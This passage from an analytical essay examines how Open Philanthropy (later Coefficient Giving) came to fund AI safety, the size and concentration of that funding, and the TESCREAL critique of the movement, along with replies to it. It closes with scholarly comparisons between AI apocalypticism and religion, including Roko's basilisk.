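Karnofsky also doubted the organisation itself, which had few impressive achievements and no clear measures for outsiders to judge it by. Supporters often told him that its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an immense reward in return. However implausible the promise, the stranger can always name a reward so large that multiplying it by the probability of receiving it favours handing over the wallet. Karnofsky still took the cause seriously, and suggested that donors who cared about extinction put money aside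 for better organisations. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or had not been clearly answered by the institute. By 2015 Muehlhauser was working for Open Philanthropy.

That year the foundation reversed its decisions on both AI safety and MIRI. According to Taillandier and colleagues, it did so after a "shallow investigation" that consisted of informal discussions with researchers and investors who had publicly warned about global catastrophes. People chosen this way were likely to say the danger was real.

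In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had long wondered why so few people with relevant expertise seemed worried about AI risk, and had guessed that they had good reasons they hadn't bothered to explain. He changed his mind after getting to know AI researchers, seeing the reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and hearing reports from a safety conference in Puerto Rico. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. In his view, the problem was partly technical and partly social, and no branch of computer science had a natural reason to study it.

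This conclusion removed an objection, but it was not evidence of danger. Experts' lack of concern counts against a claim only if they have examined it; otherwise, the donor still doesn't know whether the claim is true. Karnofsky went further in a longer write-up that Taillandier and colleagues quote, saying he knew of no one who had clearly put more thought into the relevant issues than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. Haas had expected an epistemic community to enter politics with its expertise already recognised, but here a donor decided whose expertise to recognise and then funded more of it.

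Karnofsky had also changed his mind about two other things. He had come to trust effective altruists more, and he now thought that a project could do a lot of good without quick feedback, partly because he had read about past philanthropists who seemed to have reasoned their way to remarkable results. He acknowledged that the three changes had influenced one another, which makes them weaker than three independent reasons would be. His new view of AI risk had improved his opinion of effective altruists, who had drawn much of the attention to the issue. He added that he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

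In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky justified making AI a major priority for 2016 by its extremely high importance, high neglectedness and "reasonable" tractability. His new position still did not rest on the argument from tiny probabilities. In the longer write-up, Karnofsky (2016) recalled rejecting the claim, made to him by MIRI's supporters, that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. An objection to the 10¹⁶ calculation is therefore not enough to refute him.

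Taillandier and colleagues conclude that the foundation relied primarily on "entrepreneurial intuition". Intuition was only part of it, since Karnofsky listed his reasons and said what had changed them. But he offered hardly any numbers for effective altruists' largest bet on AI, despite their reputation for calculating everything. He wrote that the foundation had designed its process to give major weight to the views of individual leaders and programme officers.

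### Doubts inside the movement

Some of the computer scientists interviewed saw working on safety as more a moral choice than a scientific one. One graduate student had thought the safety arguments conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, but changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the branch of philosophy concerned with how to value the lives of future people. A professor said he might spend more time on safety if he were a better person, but that he would then lose his funding and have to support fewer students. A foundation can remove that obstacle by paying for the research.

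A researcher at Open Philanthropy saw "a little bit of a disconnect" between leaders who had moved towards existential risk and the rest of the community. A fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute said effective altruists had started with global health because it offered fairly crisp measures of the cost of saving a life. Once they counted astronomical numbers of future people, malaria and deworming looked like minor causes. He hoped this was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult".

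Taillandier and colleagues don't report how many interviewees shared these doubts, so the quotations can't show how common they were. They do suggest that not everyone in the movement simply believed its figures, because some of the most sceptical remarks came from people whose employers promoted the new priorities.

### Grants without feedback

Donors to global health can find out that they were wrong. In 2012, Giving What We Can revised its estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness because the underlying figures contained serious errors. A leading deworming charity later lost its place among GiveWell's top-rated charities. Forecasts about cultured meat can also be checked, against actual prices, but this takes longer. One promoter projected competitive prices within about a decade, while Animal Charity Evaluators thought 10 to 70 years more realistic.

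In their handbook chapter *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff point out that extinction would happen only once, and that if it never happens, nobody can say whether any grant prevented it, or which one. Environmental donors can measure carbon emissions or water quality, but AI safety donors have no direct measure of their main goal. They must rely on indirect signs of progress, and they need a theory of how the danger will develop to choose those signs. Donors with different theories can disagree about whether the same result is good news.

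The foundation's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 is a much-discussed example. Some people in the community say that it helped OpenAI succeed and so hastened dangerous AI. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or slightly earlier, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety. Both arguments depend on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe. If the defenders are right that the money would have been replaced, the foundation bought only influence, and the grant was justified only if that influence was worth $30 million.

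Grantees can face the same uncertainty. Lightcone Infrastructure, which Campos and Schiff describe as central to the sector, shut down one of its core programmes over serious doubts about whether it had done more good than harm, given its opportunities to speed up AI.

Universities had no degrees in AI safety, so early funders also had little evidence for judging applicants, and they backed individuals and teams without the usual credentials. Some approaches still have no more than a few dozen researchers. If a donor overlooks one of these, it may never produce the results that would have shown the donor's mistake.

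Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) lists what a decade of grants has produced. National AI safety institutes have adopted foundation-funded tests of AI models' abilities in hacking and biology. More than 4,500 people have enrolled in online courses, and the training scheme MATS reports that 80 per cent of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them at AI companies. The training figures measure the growth of the field rather than any reduction in risk. Members of the AI safety community also disagree about whether safety jobs at AI companies help or harm, and so about whether the alumni who take them count as successes.

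### The sums

According to Taillandier and colleagues, the foundation directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023. Campos and Schiff put its grants to the field at $330 million by 2023. Taillandier and colleagues' figure of $211 million for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley is almost certainly wrong. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) records $5,555,550 for the centre's launch, and Open Philanthropy later added $200,000. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, records a renewal of $11,955,246 in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). The three grants total about $17.7 million, a twelfth of the paper's figure.

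The mistake affects the paper's argument because Taillandier and colleagues treat the foundation's grants as evidence of an ambition to develop academic expertise. Giving $211 million to one university centre would have been strong evidence of that ambition. On the corrected figure, OpenAI received considerably more than the Berkeley centre, and MIRI received $14 million, nearly as much as the centre.

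Giving has since grown quickly. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research.

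The foundation is hurrying because it thinks AI may transform the world within a few years. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The foundation approved $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Speed makes sense if time is short, but it means less checking beforehand, and donors in this field can't count on results to reveal their mistakes afterwards.

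The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online digest for people who seek or give grants, has estimates for the main funders. In millions of dollars, they are:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Others | about 29 | about 63 |
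| Total | about 554 | about 1,793 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72 per cent to 56 per cent, although its giving more than doubles. The estimates are rough. Longview's figure for 2026, for example, is double what it appeared to have moved by June. They also count some money twice, because Coefficient Giving funds organisations that make their own grants. The list covers only grantmakers, so it excludes AI companies' spending on their own safety teams.

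The growth also weakens part of the original case for funding AI safety. A million dollars would have added 0.18 per cent to the total for 2025, but adds only 0.06 per cent to the total for 2026. By the foundation's own criteria, AI safety is now about a third as neglected as it was a year ago. In 2025 Coefficient Giving estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion a year, was about 20 times larger than AI safety philanthropy. If climate giving has not changed, it is now five to eight times larger. For an extra dollar to do as much good as before, the problem must have become more important or easier to work on. The foundation thinks it has become easier, because there are more qualified researchers and today's models make new kinds of safety research possible.

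### One funder and the range of opinion

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares Coefficient Giving's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Lewars advises wealthy donors and runs a fund of his own, which he discloses as a conflict of interest. He judges concentration by whether another funder could take over if the main one stopped giving, and he thinks none could for many grantees. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Such influence doesn't appear in grant records, because an organisation may drop an idea before anyone has refused to fund it.

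The foundation accepts much of this. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it provided a "concentrated share" of the money and said other funders could correct its blind spots. It had been slow to see that technical safety work was becoming more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund was already supporting some. It also said some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but might not suit Good Ventures, its largest source of money.

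Coefficient Giving's standing answer to the charge of narrowness is a policy called worldview diversification, under which it puts significant resources behind each world view it finds highly plausible, instead of backing only its best guess. *OpenPhil's Update on Cause Prioritization* (2018) named three that were especially important to the foundation: one that gives very high value to the long-term future, one that aims to help people living now, and one that also gives significant weight to animals. Its newer statement, *Worldview Diversification*, includes a world view centred on scientific and technological progress.

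The policy does affect where the money goes. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving has gone to global health, which would make little sense if they had relied entirely on the 10¹⁶ calculation. But the policy spreads money between causes, and the worry is about the range of opinion within one cause, AI. Support for malaria nets does not help someone who thinks the community has misunderstood AI. A list of grants to people who reject the foundation's view of AI would be a better answer.

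More funders would help only if they judged independently. If each funder overlooks half of all good but unusual projects, five independent funders together miss only 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. But more funders also make it more likely that a harmful project gets funded, since it needs only one backer. Lewars, following earlier work, calls this the unilateralist's curse. If each funder has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. With fifteen funders it is 54 per cent. Lewars expects fewer than fifteen large funders and wants them to compare notes, which would reduce the danger but also make their judgments less independent. If they all hired from the same small circle, they would tend to make the same mistakes, so extra funders would add less to both the number of good projects found and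 the risk of funding harmful ones.

Shared advice could have the same result. The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice* reports that the foundation expanded its work advising other donors in 2025. Those donors had already given more than $300 million to causes it recommended, mostly for global health. If new AI safety donors follow the same advice, the field will gain funders faster than it gains independent judgements about what to fund.

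The largest new fortunes are at Anthropic, whose seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Early in 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledge at $37.8 billion. After the company's shares began trading, KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put it at $112 billion, more than 60 times the expected total funding for AI safety in 2026. The pledge is not limited to AI safety, and many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

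This money would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz, but the new donors belong to much the same network. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its co-founders. Moskovitz invested in the company in 2021. He and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million in late 2025, into a non-profit vehicle, partly to dispel the perception of a conflict of interest. Campos and Schiff warn that close ties to AI companies may already discourage funders from supporting work the companies would find hostile. A safety group that depended on Anthropic fortunes would have another reason for caution, because its income would rise and fall with the company's share price.

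## The TESCREAL argument

Some funders of AI safety have also funded AI companies, as Moskovitz did with Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations that work on existential risk, was an early investor in DeepMind. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres think such people belong to a single movement. They make this case in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), which *First Monday* published in the same special issue as the study by Ahmed and colleagues. Torres told Hendrix about spending ten years in the movement, often working on AI safety.

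Gebru and Torres asked which ideologies were driving the race to build AGI. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they drew on leading figures' own writings, journalists' investigations of projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These sources can show what prominent people wrote and whom they paid, but not how many people who work on AI share those views.

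Torres made the acronym from the initials of seven movements, in roughly the order they appeared:

- Transhumanism is the hope of overcoming biological limits such as ageing with technology.
- Extropianism was the first organised form of modern transhumanism, a libertarian movement whose members expected intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that self-improving AI will cause a break in history, after which change will be too fast for people to understand.
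- Cosmism, in the version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published in 2010, is the hope that people will merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalism is the LessWrong community's effort to reason better.
- Effective altruism is the search for the most good that money or work can do.
- Longtermism is the priority that many effective altruists give to the far future.

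### The premises and their evidence

The argument has five premises:

1. The seven movements descend from Anglo-American eugenics, mainly through transhumanism.
2. The same people, organisations and donors turn up in several of them.
3. Their members share a vision of a technological utopia, which AGI could either create or destroy.
4. The discriminatory attitudes of the early eugenicists persist among them.
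5. These ideas, and not profit alone, drive the race to build AGI.

Gebru and Torres conclude that talk of "safety" helps the builders of AGI evade accountability for harm they are already doing. This doesn't follow from the premises alone and needs separate evidence about what companies do, because a company whose founders had never heard of transhumanism could use talk of safety in the same way.

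The TESCREAL argument traces transhumanism back to eugenics, a word Francis Galton coined in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. Eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children and tried to stop others from having any. California ran a forced sterilisation programme from 1909 to 1979. The main link to transhumanism is the biologist Julian Huxley, who, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* recounts, wrote in 1957 that humanity could transcend itself by controlling heredity and soon afterwards became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres describe a second wave of eugenics in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvement within a generation and supporters presented it as a personal choice.

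Huxley's two roles make the connection between eugenics and transhumanism hard to deny. The connection is much weaker for effective altruism, which began with global poverty. *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopaedia entry by Torres, traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as to eugenics. Descent from Huxley proves little by itself, since he also helped found the World Wildlife Fund and nobody calls conservation eugenic for that reason. People abhor eugenics mainly for its coercion and racism, so it matters whether transhumanists inherited those or only the wish to improve human beings.

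**Overlap.** The connections are easy to find among founders and donors. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on the Extropian mailing list, and Thiel, DeepMind's first major investor, also gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. Bankman-Fried's companies provided $500 million of the $704 million that Anthropic raised within a year of its founding. But some of the links are weak. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy as money for Elon Musk's company xAI, although the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

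Torres is also inconsistent about who belongs. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, which would mean at least four of the seven ideologies, but later as anyone "linked to more than one". An effective altruist who accepts longtermism but nothing else on the list meets only the second definition. There is good evidence of a well-connected leadership, but it doesn't establish a movement that includes everyone linked to two of the ideologies.

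Gebru and Torres support their claim of a shared utopia with quotations from their subjects. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected technology to eradicate illness, and Goertzel looked forward to "future magic". Bostrom said an AGI with the wrong goals would lead to doom by default, but he still wanted people to build one with the right goals. Gebru and Torres see the hope of utopia and the fear of apocalypse as parts of the same view of AGI.

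Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* attacks the acronym but accepts much of this. Brennan observes that Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely while Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would stand out to a medieval peasant. The comparison also shows the limits of the premise, because it would be a mistake to blame both parties for a law that only one of them supported.

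**Discriminatory attitudes.** The most damaging document is a 1996 email to the Extropian list in which Nick Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student, claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Torres found the email and described it in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. In 2023 Bostrom apologised for using a racial slur in the email but, according to Torres, did not withdraw the claim about intelligence. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, said that leaders of the movement had tested a scoring system that deducted points from people with an IQ below 120.

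Torres also quotes Bostrom on the possibility that humanity might become less intelligent because less intelligent people have more children. Torres omits that Bostrom, who listed this as an existential risk, thought evolution was too slow for it to matter much. The evidence about named, influential people is serious, but a collection of quotations can't show that the attitudes are "pervasive", as Gebru and Torres claim. They would need a survey comparing members with other computer scientists.

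**The race to build AGI.** Torres told Hendrix that profit was half, or perhaps less, of the explanation for the leading AI companies, and that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be discussing AGI. The founders' histories offer some support for this. Legg, for example, who was once on the Extropian list, suggested the term "artificial general intelligence" before co-founding DeepMind.

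But the ambition to build machines capable of the most advanced human thought is older than the movement. It was in the 1955 proposal that launched AI as a field, two years before Huxley's essay. The ideologies help explain why particular people founded DeepMind and Anthropic when they did, but they explain less about the later investment by Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which Torres accepts those companies made because they expected to profit.

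### Safety as an excuse

Gebru and Torres begin their argument about accountability with a point Ahmed also makes, that engineers need to know what a system is for. AGI is supposed to do any job, so nobody can write a complete test for it, and companies that pursue it release systems without knowing which uses are safe. Meta advertised that its model Galactica could summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more, then withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Developing these systems also harms other people. Kenyan workers, for example, earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters.

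The companies then describe their systems as thinking beings or as threats to humanity, which draws attention away from the people who built them. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* accuses the movement to build AGI of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

The harms are real, but Gebru and Torres have less evidence that talk of safety helps companies escape the consequences. The clearest proof would be a company that avoided a lawsuit or a regulation because it had warned about extinction. Meta's Galactica is a poor example, since the public found its faults within days and Meta withdrew it. Testers can also learn useful things about a general model without a complete test. They can check whether it helps with biological weapons, or whether it rates the same job application differently when the applicant's name changes.

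Better evidence comes from the companies' own safety frameworks, which list the dangers that would make an AI developer add safeguards or hold back a model. According to *Whose Safety?*, most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, but have no threshold for racial discrimination. A company could therefore keep every promise in its framework while its model disadvantaged Black applicants for jobs or housing. Exceptions include Nvidia's framework, which covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. The omission shows that "safety" can leave out a serious harm, but not that companies adopted the word for that purpose.

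### Builders and people who warn

The accusation of evading accountability makes most sense when applied to those who warn about AGI while building it. OpenAI said in 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and kept trying to build it. Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and founded xAI three months later.

Yudkowsky has no AI product to justify and wants the research to stop, but Gebru and Torres still place him in the same movement. Torres argues that "doomers" and "accelerationists" want much the same future and disagree about whether AGI will get them there. That may be true of their hopes for the future, but a company that wants to train its next model gains little from an ally who wants to ban the training. Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, according to Brennan, and so is closer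 to Yudkowsky on policy than to Andreessen.

Critics can also apply the label by association. People of Color in Tech (2023) reported a tweet in which Gebru said that Yoshua Bengio had "FULLY" aligned himself with the bundle, pointing to his writing on "rogue AI" and his citations of people like Bostrom. But Bengio can find an argument of Bostrom's useful enough to cite without sharing his hopes for a posthuman civilisation.

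People who only warn about AI face a different charge, that they distract from present harm. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gave critics an example when an interviewer asked him about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that the other issues would not matter once everyone was extinct. The remark shows his priorities, but only evidence about the press and governments could show whether such warnings reduced attention to surveillance.

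### Effective altruism as a Trojan horse

In *Effective Altruism*, Mollie Gleiberman (2023) makes the stronger claim that effective altruism is a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. She was a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp and released this draft chapter as a working paper, asking for comments.

Gleiberman's history starts in the late 1990s, when the Extropians' hostility to government had become a liability for transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to take them seriously. Bostrom, David Pearce, James Hughes and others founded more respectable organisations. In a 2002 strategy document, Hughes argued that transhumanists would win more support if they abandoned their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and asked governments to make new technologies safe and distribute them fairly. Gleiberman calls the result "transhumanitarianism", the presentation of transhumanist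 aims as a way to save lives. Yudkowsky's institute was already making this appeal to donors in 2002, when it asked whether a small donation could do more good anywhere else.

Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) gave the idea a philosophical form. He estimated that colonising our supercluster of galaxies one second earlier would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. He concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because extinction would prevent all the lives that could follow. As a simplified example, if space could support a constant population for a billion years, a delay of *d* years would lose a fraction *d*/10⁹ of the possible lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by *p* would save an expected fraction *p* of them. The two are equal when *d* = *p* × 10⁹, so reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years.

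Gleiberman interprets the emphasis on safety as "inoculation", in which people admit a project's flaws to protect it from attack. Bostrom's reasoning offers a simpler explanation. Anyone who wanted the transhumanist future and accepted his arithmetic would put safety before speed even if the project had no critics.

Gleiberman's best evidence is the continuity between the Extropians' goals and those of longtermists. She finds the same interest in space, superintelligence and prediction markets in the Extropians' early lists and in the projects that the FTX Future Fund wanted to support. But a Trojan horse also requires concealment, and Ahmed's account of forum users agreeing to play down a project's link to effective altruism is some evidence of that. Hughes's document is ambiguous, since he may simply have believed that governments should make technology safe and fair. The donations are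 harder to reconcile with a disguise, because Tuna and Moskovitz have given more to global health than to any other cause. It seems likely that transhumanists shaped longtermism and that longtermism then changed effective altruism, but Gleiberman has not shown that anyone designed the whole movement to bring this about.

### Anti-Blackness and AI safety

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro extend Gebru and Torres's argument to anti-Blackness, drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter argues that modern Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as if he were humanity itself. A field that shares this view could claim to protect humanity while overlooking most people. Silva and Oduro conclude that AI safety neglects anti-Black harm because of its intellectual roots.

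They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. As they had expected, research on anti-Black harm was absent from the conferences that publish safety work, safety researchers relied on measurements of models, and researchers generally called racial harm "bias" rather than a safety problem. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it central. Direct harm to society came up in 11 per cent of safety papers, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

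Part of the result follows from how they sorted the papers. Each paper could belong to only one category, and they defined ethics to include discrimination but did not include it in safety. The models would therefore usually have put a paper about a racist chatbot under ethics, however much its author cared about safety. Another result largely avoids this problem because it covers every category. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in safety terms.

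The same figures make eugenics an unlikely explanation for the neglect of race. Three ethics conferences published 55 per cent of the race-focused papers. The machine learning and language conferences published the remaining 114 or so, about one in 600 of their roughly 67,600 papers. Most of these conferences' papers have nothing to do with AI safety, so the neglect extends across the wider discipline and needs an explanation that does too.

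Silva and Oduro's moral argument doesn't depend on the ancestry. They consider anti-Blackness, which helped to justify slavery and colonialism, catastrophic by any reasonable standard. Researchers who say they want to prevent catastrophes can answer that they mean extinction, but then they have to explain why the broader word "safety" should be reserved for their work.

### Objections and replies

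Brennan's main objection is that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other galaxies. Brennan also objects that the definitions overlap, and calls cosmism a near-synonym for extropianism.

Gebru and Torres partly answer this by saying that the ideologies drive the AGI race even though not everyone who works on AGI accepts them. Torres has also said that effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare don't count as TESCREALists. This limit is sensible, but it makes the label less useful for judging a particular researcher, because a critic must first find out what that researcher believes.

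Brennan also rejects the claim that the movement is dangerous. Torres asks what its members would refuse to do for a paradise with trillions of people, and cites Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better to torture one person for 50 years than to let a vast number of people each suffer a barely noticeable eye irritation. Brennan replies that moral philosophers routinely invent repugnant cases to test their principles, and that Torres has little evidence of anyone acting on these. 80,000 Hours advises against harmful jobs, and effective altruists condemned Bankman-Fried's fraud. Pointing to that condemnation is a little too easy, since he was one of the movement's most prominent figures and had made his fortune in order to give it away. But this doesn't show that the philosophy caused his crime.

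Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Toby Ord puts the chance of climate change causing human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who thought no other risk was larger would have to consider banning aeroplanes, so longtermists who focus on AI do so because they think AI is more dangerous. This is correct for comparisons between extinction risks, where the value of the future multiplies both sides and cancels out, but not for comparisons between extinction and discrimination or low pay. On Ord's figure, the expected loss is 8 million lives if only the 8 billion people now alive count, and ten trillion if 10¹⁶ future people count. Gebru and Torres are concerned with this second kind of comparison, in which philosophy matters a great deal.

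Brennan finally objects to Torres's calls, in other writings, to slow or halt technological innovation and end economic growth. Premature babies and many disabled people, Brennan argues, depend on technology to survive. This is a strong reply to those proposals, but *The TESCREAL bundle* makes the much milder recommendation to build systems with a defined purpose that engineers can test. Torres told Hendrix that harsh criticism could help people get the benefits of AI, and Burrell, the special issue's co-editor, said that none of its contributors wanted to stop building technology. Brennan's article also leaves the eugenics charge largely unanswered.

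Other critics come from the left, including James Hughes, whose strategy document Gleiberman uses as evidence. Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh compare the attack on TESCREAL to a conspiracy theory and want the left to have its own futurism. They were still disputing the acronym on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). Torres conceded to Hendrix that the complaint that the left has no equally compelling vision may have some merit. Burrell refused to offer a competing vision and said she would rather apply technology to particular problems, such as diagnosing a disease.

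Members of the community have objected to the label. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, a defender of the label says TESCREALists can reasonably dislike the name, but their dislike doesn't change what they are. A LessWrong user replies that one could say the same of any slur, and complains that the post cites plenty of sources for what transhumanists believe but none for its most serious accusations.

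*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies the same historical method to the critics, tracing their rhetoric to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. If a view's ancestry could refute it, both sides' views would be open to refutation. It would be a genetic fallacy to infer from the history of transhumanism that AI is harmless, but Gebru and Torres need not make that inference. They say that the old attitudes persist today, which people can check.

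### Which premises survive

The claim that founders and donors overlap withstands criticism best, followed by the claim that they share a vision of the future, which even Brennan recognises. Both claims are about leaders, not everyone who works on AI safety. Transhumanism did descend from eugenics, but this adds little to the argument unless the discriminatory attitudes were passed on too, and the evidence for those attitudes concerns particular people. The TESCREAL ideologies were probably important in founding several companies, but Torres goes too far in saying that nobody would be talking about AGI without these ideologies.

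A narrower version of the conclusion about accountability still holds. A company can call a model safe under a framework that ignores discrimination, regardless of its founders' beliefs. Critics can point to the framework as evidence without proving that anyone at the company is a transhumanist.

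## Rationalist groups compared with religions and cults

According to *Whose Safety?*, Gebru and Torres also compare the TESCREAL movements to Christianity, because both contrast a utopia with an apocalypse. Scholars of religion had made the comparison earlier, mostly about futurists and transhumanists rather than people who work on AI safety. Journalists and some former members have since used the harsher word "cult" for groups of rationalists. Calling a group a cult accuses it of harming its own members, which a resemblance to religious beliefs can't establish.

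### Geraci and "apocalyptic AI"

Much of this work draws on the scholar of religion Robert Geraci. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: people felt alienated in the present world, longed for a heavenly one, and expected to receive purified bodies so that they could live in it. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI.

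His main examples were Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In their books, the body is the source of alienation because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. Evolution takes the place of God and leads inevitably to immensely intelligent machines. People then copy their minds into machines and live forever as software. Moravec and Kurzweil also expected to bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail.

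Almost none of these authors believed in God. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci argued that they had absorbed the pattern from the religious culture around them, and he used Japan as a contrast. Shinto priests there often performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature. So robots could have a place in Japanese religious life without any promise of escape from the body. But Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and a similarity between two stories doesn't prove that one came from the other.

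Geraci also looked for these beliefs among people who build robots. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. In a survey that a robotics website helped promote, 30 per cent of hobbyists had read at least one of the books, though they did not necessarily believe the claims. Geraci concluded that robotics research did not depend on these promises. He thought they mattered because they influenced what the public and governments expected, and noted that the US Congress had invited Kurzweil to speak in favour of a nanotechnology bill.

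His account fits the AI safety community less well than it fits Kurzweil. In an ancient apocalypse, God guarantees that the righteous will win. In Kurzweil's version, the laws of technological progress provide a similar guarantee. Yudkowsky expects the companies that build superintelligence to lose control of it and everyone to die as a result, including the people who predicted it.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, applies Geraci's work to the present debate and compares warnings of AI doom with a list of dates people have predicted for the end of the world. The list is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date without evidence, but it doesn't reliably show how often such warnings are wrong, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction.

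### Singler's fieldwork

The anthropologist Beth Singler came closer to studying the rationalists when she attended a two-day transhumanist conference at a British university. A society of mostly undergraduate philosophers had gathered 50 to 60 people, about four men to every woman. One speaker told them they had a duty to end suffering, partly by altering humans to be happier from birth. In a discussion group, Singler remarked that the society's search for the ultimate basis of goodness sounded like religious talk about a deity, which the members strongly denied.

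During the conference, a computer beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, which pleased a speaker who had bet another academic on when this would happen. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call AI a millenarian project, one that awaits a transformed world, because its ultimate goal always seems to be in the future. The bet is a small counterexample, since it shows that people in this movement make some predictions they can lose money on and sometimes win.

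Singler also studied LessWrong, mainly by reading it without posting. Her best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. It could punish even the dead by simulating them. Merely hearing the argument puts the listener in danger, so it is named after a mythical beast that kills with a look. Singler compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible penalty for disbelief is infinite. Some users noticed the likeness themselves and said they had first heard the idea at Sunday school.

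Yudkowsky wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to some readers, and he banned the subject for five years. Later accounts dismissed the reports of panic as exaggerated. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* cites Singler's work on the basilisk when it describes some of LessWrong's thought experiments as implicitly religious. That description fits the basilisk, but one notorious post is weak evidence of what the forum's users ordinarily believe. In LessWrong's 2016 survey, 84 per cent of those who answered the question held no religious views, although only 30 per cent came from non-religious families. Many had probably grown up with the stories that Geraci thinks influenced writers on AI, but so had many people who never worried about AI.

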